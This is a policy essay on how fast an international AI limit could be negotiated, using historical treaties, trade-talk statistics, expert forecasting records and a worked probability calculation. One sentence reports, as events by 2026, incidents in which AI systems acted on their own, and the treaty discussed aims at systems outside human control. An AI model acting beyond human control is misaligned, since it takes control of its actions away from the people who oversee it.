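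The lists explain whether states restrain themselves, not how quickly they agree. This may be why military value matters so much more in the lists than in the table. Governments can quickly ban a weapon that some armies value if those armies' governments don't join, but the ban then restrains fewer of the people who would use the weapon.

Scharre and Lamberth also found that complete bans tend to hold up better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. Limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, for example, collapsed in wartime. The finding is compatible with the case for narrow scope if drafters choose a small category and ban all of it. The drafters of the cluster munitions treaty did this partly by writing a simple prohibition and putting the exceptions into the definition of "cluster munition", which allowed Australia to keep an artillery shell that releases two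 anti-tank weapons.

Selection is still a problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, though a smaller one. Its summary table covers more than 40 attempts, including failures such as the medieval ban on crossbows. But nearly all the entries are rules that somebody adopted or restraints that armies practised, and the table omits the Baruch Plan and the fissile material talks. It is therefore better evidence about which rules last than about which negotiations succeed.

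### How long negotiations last

Statistical studies measure duration directly, and the best evidence comes from trade. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, collected the start and end dates of talks on 88 regional trade agreements. The talks took 28 months on average. They then estimated how each characteristic changed the chance that unfinished talks would end in a deal on a given day.

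Talks took longer when they involved more parties or countries from different regions. The estimates imply that doubling the number of parties cuts the daily chance of a deal by about 36 per cent, and that including more than one region halves it. Talks finished sooner between countries that were richer or more open to trade.

Worldwide trade talks also tended to take longer with more participants, though the pattern is rougher. The 23 participants in the 1947 round needed six months, while the round that began in 1986 had 123 participants and lasted 91 months. But 38 participants finished in seven months in 1951, and 26 took 22 months a decade later, so the number of participants alone does not explain the delays. The Chernobyl conventions are an even stronger exception, because 62 states agreed on the texts in under four weeks, though the texts required little of them.

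*Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) examined the negotiation of 168 multilateral agreements. When an international organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer, but talks on other subjects were shorter. The Chernobyl conventions, which began with IAEA drafts and were negotiated quickly, fit the second result. If the same holds for AI, a first proposal from a UN body might speed up an agreement on reporting accidents but slow down one on weapons. This is only a guess, because the study's abstract does not explain the difference.

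How long a treaty is meant to last also matters. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) finds that, in a random sample of agreements, those without an expiry date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. This is probably because states will live with a permanent treaty's terms for decades, so they have more reason to hold out for better ones. An AI limit that lapsed after three years unless governments renewed it would give them less reason to hold out, and they could revise it as the technology changed. But it would also make it easy for each government to leave by declining to renew.

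Depth is also on the statistical list. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) cites earlier research that links the length of trade talks to the depth of commitments, as the chemical weapons talks would suggest.

Most of this research, like the popular list, draws only on negotiations that succeeded. Moser and Rose included only agreements that governments had signed, and Simonelli studied only negotiations that had led to agreements. Such data can show why one successful negotiation took longer than another, but not why the fissile material talks never produced a text, because talks that produced no agreement are left out.

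### Features that negotiators made

Negotiators helped create several of the five features. Test-ban negotiators dropped underground tests from the ban, most CFC substitutes came after the Montreal Protocol, and campaigners helped change the Pentagon's position on lasers. The five features leave out an existing draft, which people can also prepare in advance. Scharre and Lamberth think the mine ban probably made the cluster munitions ban easier eleven years later. But a draft is not enough by itself, since the chemical weapons delegates had one for eight years before they agreed on a treaty.

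Negotiators who are close to agreement have a reason to drop whatever still divides them, so some of the fast treaties may be narrow because their governments were already determined to sign. This weakens the case for giving narrow scope a high score. The partial test ban is less open to this objection, because its narrow scope was already in the offer that failed in 1962.

A feature that people can create is less useful for forecasting but more useful for planning. Nobody has yet found a narrow version of an AI agreement, but that is a poor reason to write one off. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that research could make offensive and defensive uses of AI easier to tell apart. Military value is harder to change, and no government can responsibly create a shock.

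Some treaties also succeeded with very few of the features. The mine ban had only two of the five by the table's rules, and one of those is disputable. Other advantages can compensate. The INF Treaty, for example, had complicated rules, which usually make agreement harder, but only two governments had to accept them. Scharre and Lamberth say several detailed American-Soviet treaties succeeded partly for this reason and partly because they applied in peacetime, when governments were less tempted to break them.

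A limit on AI development could likewise begin with only two governments. But each would have a veto, as Pakistan does over a fissile material treaty, so the terms would have to be acceptable to whichever government liked them less.

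## Is pessimism about an AI treaty the same mistake observers made before?

On 8 May 1963, eleven weeks before negotiators initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty, a reporter mentioned to President Kennedy a general feeling that the prospects for a treaty were zero. Kennedy replied that he was "not hopeful at all" (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

Supporters of an AI treaty like stories about treaties that succeeded after experts called them hopeless, because they suggest that today's sceptics could be wrong too. But nobody collects the cases where an expert called a treaty hopeless and no treaty followed. Diplomats who have just negotiated a difficult treaty may also remember the odds as worse than they seemed at the time, so a statement made before the outcome is better evidence than a later memory.

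### What Kennedy had given up on

Seven weeks earlier, on 21 March, Kennedy had called his hopes only "somewhat dimmed". He said the Soviet Union had accepted the principle of inspections and the two sides were arguing over whether to have seven or three. By May he had seen no movement since December, and he feared that if the two sides missed their chance that year, they would never get another.

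In May, Kennedy was pessimistic about a ban with inspections, and he was right. The treaty of July 1963 left out underground tests, and governments did not finish negotiating a complete ban until 1996. On 17 July, three days into the Moscow talks, Kennedy was hopeful again, but mainly about a ban on tests that other countries could detect without inspections. If he made a mistake in May, it was overlooking a smaller treaty that his own government had already offered.

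Craig Hosmer, the Republicans' spokesman on test bans in Congress, made a clearer mistake. When Kennedy announced the Moscow talks in June, Hosmer said that begging for a treaty there "will prove fruitless", according to *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed* (1963), a 12 June report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The negotiators had a text six weeks later. Hosmer argued that the whole history of talks with Communists showed that soft positions were futile. He was also attacking a president of the other party.

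The mood had changed quickly. The next day, The Press' editorial *Almost A Nuclear Summit* (1963) attributed the revival to Khrushchev's "surprising endorsement" of a proposal that Washington and London had made two weeks before. Observers in May had judged the prospects from the two governments' positions, but one leader could change his government's position within a month.

Low expectations did not stop Kennedy from trying. In March he said that without a test ban there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that this fear was why he kept working on it. (In 1970 there were five, or six counting Israel.)

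### Did anyone expect the ozone treaty?

Benedick, who led the American delegation, told the American Physical Society in 2001 that few observers in 1986 and 1987 had thought strong international controls on CFCs were possible. They had good reasons for doubt, because computer models of the ozone layer produced different results each time scientists refined them, nobody had measured the predicted loss over populated latitudes, and dozens of industries used the chemicals.

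Documents from the time are more hopeful. His own delegation's report on the first round of talks, the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients* (1986), described differences that the parties had narrowed but not resolved. Only 25 governments came, though the organisers had expected 55. But the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union seemed ready to shift their positions, and the delegation agreed with a newspaper that "all the movement is in the right direction".

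By the end of April 1987, delegates expected to sign an agreement in Montreal that September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). In a confidential memo, *Ozone Protection Negotiations*, the senior State Department official Negroponte (1987) wrote that the countries were "within reach of agreement". The draft he summarised would freeze CFCs, cut them by 20 per cent and later cut them by a further 30, adding up to the halving that governments adopted four months later. Some delegations thought the draft too weak and others too strong, but Negroponte reported general agreement that the final protocol would probably look much like it.

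Benedick may still be right about outsiders, who knew less than the delegates, and about 1986, when the negotiating positions were further apart. But he named no doubters, and anyone who followed the talks closely could see the result coming several months ahead.

### The offer that Moscow was supposed to refuse

In November 1981, President Reagan offered to cancel the new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and some older missiles. This "zero option" is the best-known arms proposal that experts dismissed but that later became a treaty.

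The first reactions to Reagan's proposal were mixed. West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt called it a realistic basis for negotiations, according to The Press' *U.S. to propose big N-arms cut in Europe* (1981), and Reuters (1981) reported support from America's NATO allies. The Soviet news agency Tass dismissed it as a propaganda ploy that would leave the Soviet Union defenceless (NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets pour scorn on Reagan call*). US Secretary of State Alexander Haig had advised against it, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2021). Time reported that he wanted a more modest deal leaving both sides with equal numbers of warheads.

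After a year of talks, opinion was harsher. In early 1983, Time published *Playing Nuclear Poker*, Talbott's article on how the two sides had got stuck. Time reported that even the American negotiators had expected Moscow to reject the offer. The magazine called it "simply nonnegotiable" because, it argued, Moscow would never dismantle missiles that had cost billions of rubles in exchange for American missiles that were not yet in Europe and might never get there (Time).

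In 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the planned deployment of American missiles in Europe if Moscow dismantled its intermediate-range missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* mocks the arms-control experts who thought this unrealistic, since Moscow agreed to dismantle all of those missiles under the INF Treaty of 1987. The experts were wrong about the outcome, but their reasoning was fairly good. Soviet leaders did refuse to trade missiles already in place for ones that were not. Moscow agreed only after the American missiles had been in Europe for several years and Gorbachev had replaced the leaders who turned the offer down. The treaty also came six years after the offer, so it is little comfort to anyone who needs an AI treaty soon.

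Some of the pessimism was tactical. An American memo in the Reagan Library lists arguments to expect from Soviet diplomats, including that everybody knew the zero option was unrealistic. According to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, some American officials later claimed that the administration had designed the offer to be rejected so that NATO could deploy its missiles. In ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), a former official recalls that people saw the offer as an attempt to sabotage the talks.

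Likewise, when a government or company calls a limit on AI impossible, it may be making an honest forecast, but it may also be defending a policy it prefers.

### Fourteen months to ban mines

Most of the evidence that people were pessimistic about the mine ban comes from later recollections. In April 1996, governments and campaigners who wanted a ban met but didn't discuss an early draft of the treaty, because even they thought a treaty was a remote possibility. That October, 50 governments came to the conference in Ottawa, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *International Strategy Conference* page. Lloyd Axworthy ended the conference by inviting them to return in 14 months to sign a treaty.

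Many delegates were unhappy. *The Ottawa Process*, a set of lessons for campaigners, cites Canadian officials' account of "much criticism" from the government representatives in the room. The United States had been willing to promise a ban but not to accept a formal deadline, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. In a speech at the signing, published by the Acronym Institute, a Canadian speaker recalled that the hosts had first thought in terms of a handful of signatories, but they got 122.

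Delegates could criticise Axworthy's deadline without predicting that it would fail, since he had given them no warning and diplomats dislike surprises. Those who doubted that the largest military powers would sign were right.

Of these statements, only Hosmer's was a dated forecast that a fast treaty clearly proved wrong. Informed people did underestimate what was possible, but less often and less badly than in the popular stories.

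### The treaties that did not arrive on time

Overly optimistic predictions are easier to find, because organisations announce their deadlines. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that work without human control. In November 2026 governments gave their experts another two years to write a text, without deciding whether it would be binding.

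Members of the World Health Organization planned to finish a pandemic treaty by May 2024. They adopted one a year late and left one of the hardest questions, how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex. In March 2022 governments agreed to write a treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. The talks meant to finish it ended without an agreed text that December, and so did another round in August 2025.

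Officials may set an ambitious target date just to make people hurry, so a target differs from a forecast. Axworthy's deadline was also a target, and people remember it because governments met it. An advocate who cites it as proof that deadlines work should also count the deadlines that were missed.

### How often the "impossible" happens

The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how often experts are wrong, which historical anecdotes can't show. Over about two decades, he asked 284 experts to give probabilities for political and economic events and compared their forecasts with what happened. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that events the experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time.

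When experts in Tetlock's research called an event impossible, they were right about 85 per cent of the time. Expert dismissal of an AI treaty therefore deserves weight but shouldn't be treated as final. The experts did worse when they were sure that something would happen, since about a quarter of those events did not. Few of Tetlock's questions were about treaties, so the 15 per cent error rate is only a rough guide to how often experts are wrong to rule one out.

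Evidence from forecasting websites points the other way. On sites such as Metaculus, people estimate the chance that an event will happen by a given date. The site later marks each question yes or no, and more end in no. An event can miss a deadline in many ways, and people tend to write questions about dramatic changes, which are rarer than the news makes them seem.

The two findings are compatible. It is overconfident to give a treaty no chance, but a treaty expected by a particular date will usually miss it. The question sites also count a late treaty as a failure, although the pandemic treaty was still worth having in 2025. Delay could matter much more for a limit on AI development, because a treaty that arrived after the systems it was meant to prevent would be of little use.

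### Forecasts of an AI agreement

In 2023 Oliver Guest, an AI governance researcher, estimated the prospects for an agreement in which the United States and China, perhaps with other countries, would ban large training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful systems outside human control. Inspectors would check that the countries complied.

Guest thought this agreement would first need a "risk awareness moment", which he defined as a point after which concern about extreme risks is high enough to make extreme measures possible. Once officials and the public reached that point, he expected a signed agreement to take about four years, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight years.

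He started from how long earlier agreements had taken, giving more weight to the kinds he considered most relevant.

| Past agreements | Weight | Average negotiating time |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Safeguards agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 years |
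| All multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power since 1945 | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is about 4.5 years. Guest lowered it to four, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to hurry.

Without the safeguards agreements, the average would be much lower, at 3.3 years. Those agreements involved inspections, as an AI limit would, but many of the governments negotiating them had no plans for a bomb and little reason to rush. The lower end of Guest's range is two years, so he gave a treaty of this kind only about a one-in-twenty chance of taking less time than that, even if the talks succeeded.

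That assumption matters because the table includes only agreements that governments finished. Guest separately estimated the chance of serious talks at about 40 per cent, if opinion changed in both countries and advocates pushed hard. He multiplied a 60 per cent chance of getting past obstacles such as American distrust of China by a 70 per cent chance of getting past later ones, such as a failure to agree on verification. He said both numbers were his own judgement, because he had found no good data on how often proposed agreements succeed.

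A follow-up analysis from the Bristol AI Safety Centre, also in 2023, estimated when the change of opinion would come. It gave a 44 per cent chance that the change was already under way among American policymakers. For Chinese policymakers, it gave 54 per cent in one place and 57 per cent in another. If the change wasn't already under way, the analysis gave a 60 per cent chance that it would come by 2026. For the United States, these figures imply a chance of about 78 per cent that the change would come by 2026. The analysis put the chance of an agreement in time to be useful at 40 per cent or more.

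The analysis also named events that could bring about the change, such as incidents in which AI systems acted on their own, large jumps in ability, and prominent people calling for a halt. All of these had happened in some form by the end of 2026. The United States and China responded with a dialogue and an incident channel, but neither government shows signs of considering extreme measures. So far, the analysis has predicted the events better than their effect on governments.

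Leaders of AI companies have moved further than governments toward supporting common limits. If we count from 30 November 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for such limits, Guest's estimate of about four years from a change of opinion to a treaty gives a date around the end of 2030, with a range from late 2028 to late 2034. But company leaders can't sign a treaty, and his estimate starts from a change of opinion among officials and the public, which may not have happened yet.

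### Did people raise the same objections before?

One way to tell whether pessimism about an AI treaty reflects bias or a real difference from earlier cases is to check whether people made the same objections to treaties that later succeeded. Most of the common objections to an AI limit were also raised against earlier treaties.

| Objection to an AI limit | Earlier case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
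| The other side will never accept inspections | Test ban, 1958–63 | Negotiators left out the tests that needed inspectors |
| Armed forces will not give up their best weapons | SS-20 missiles, 1983 | Moscow gave them up in 1987 |
| Too much of the economy depends on it | CFCs, 1986 | Governments began with a partial cut, and substitutes followed |
| The harm is still only a theory | Ozone loss, 1987 | Governments signed before scientists had proved the cause |
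| Cheating could bring a decisive advantage | Baruch Plan, 1946 | No agreement |
| A freeze would lock in the leader's advantage | Baruch Plan; fissile material talks | No agreement |

Sceptics who rely only on the top four rows are repeating objections that other negotiators overcame. Each objection described a real obstacle that somebody had to remove or get around, but the objections were poor grounds for saying that no agreement of any kind was possible.

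The objections about cheating and about the leader's advantage have a better record, and both apply to a limit on AI development.

### Do the objections distinguish failures from successes?

A useful objection should also apply more often to treaties that failed than to treaties that succeeded. The scored comparison of 13 fast and slow negotiations suggests that the objection about high military value fails this test, while the objection that the scope is too broad to agree on passes it. The result is tentative because there are so few cases.

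The objection about locking in the leader's advantage was not part of that comparison, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is an important counterexample to it. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred other members from acquiring them. Most governments accepted, partly because the treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear power. Many also had no plans to build a bomb, or relied on an ally that had one. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

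The objection is therefore strongest for states that have both the means and the motive to catch up. China fits that description very well, but most other governments don't. They might accept a limit in exchange for access to existing models, much as earlier governments accepted limits in exchange for help with reactors.

None of this applies to an agreement to report accidents, which would not reduce the leader's advantage. People who are as pessimistic about such an agreement as they are about a limit on development are probably making the same mistake as earlier observers.

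### Have the pessimists been right so far?

A pessimist's short-term predictions are also evidence, but they are easy to get right. Suppose that from November 1958, just after the formal test-ban talks opened, a forecaster had predicted at the start of each month that there would be no treaty that month. The forecaster would have been right 56 times in a row, then wrong in July 1963, when negotiators agreed the treaty. That 98 per cent success rate would not show that the forecaster could tell when a treaty was coming.

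Sceptics of AI agreements have a similar record. In 2016 Watts thought states were unlikely to agree soon on specific rules for autonomous weapons, and ten years later they still have no treaty. Nobody has agreed to a binding limit on AI development either. But anyone who expected the Trump administration's early lack of interest in AI talks with China to last had been proved wrong by May 2026. Altman and Brockman, who argued in 2023 that trying to stop superintelligence was the risky course, now want limits.

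McGuire, who thinks the September agreement may be close to the limit of what the relationship can support, should expect little more in 2027. Someone who sees it as a first step should expect the two governments to write down which AI incidents they will report. If they did, it would count against pessimism about AI agreements in general, but it would be weak evidence that they would accept a limit on AI development. Stronger evidence would be either government agreeing to let the other's inspectors see what its AI chips were doing, even as a trial in one data centre.

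### Turning the arguments into a number

A simple calculation shows how much difference a missing condition should make. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 comparable attempts produce a fast treaty, a base rate of 10 per cent. Suppose also that a certain condition, such as a narrow scope, is missing in 20 of the 100 successes (20 per cent) and 540 of the 900 failures (60 per cent), a likelihood ratio of one third. Of the 560 attempts that lack the condition, 20 succeed, so an attempt without it has about a 3.6 per cent chance of producing a fast treaty.

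If experts have tended to set such chances too low, one might double the figure to about 7 per cent. But doubling makes sense only if the base rate or the ratio came from expert judgement, because counts of past events contain no expert pessimism to correct.

The choice of base rate matters as much as the missing condition.

| Base rate | With the condition missing | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
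| 5% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 15.4% |

Two careful people could therefore disagree by a factor of four or more just because they compared AI with different sets of past treaties.

If AI lacks all five of the usual conditions and each absence has a likelihood ratio of one third, a pessimist could go further and multiply the odds by a third five times. The chance would then fall from 10 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,200.

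This would be wrong because the conditions are not independent. When a technology has high military value, major powers are less likely to support a limit, and negotiators find it harder to agree on a narrow ban. Treating each condition as separate evidence therefore counts much of the same evidence several times. If the five conditions were always missing together, knowing that all five were absent would add nothing to knowing that one was, and the chance would still be 3.6 per cent.

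Reality is usually somewhere in between. Suppose that, of the 560 attempts that lacked the first condition, 16 of the 20 successes and 486 of the 540 failures also lacked a second. An attempt that lacked both would then have a 16 in 502 chance of success, or about 3.2 per cent. Multiplying by another third would have given 1.2 per cent. A proper calculation for all five conditions would require knowing how often they were missing together, and 13 hand-picked negotiations are far too few to show that. In that small sample, shocks and low military value also had ratios close to 1, so their absence should barely change the estimate.

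Even if the 7 per cent figure is correct, it applies to only one attempt. The United States proposed a partial test ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962 before it got one in 1963. Five independent attempts at 7 per cent each would give about a 30 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because whatever stopped one usually stops the next. Trying again helps most when something has changed, such as a government's leader or the means of checking what the other side is doing.
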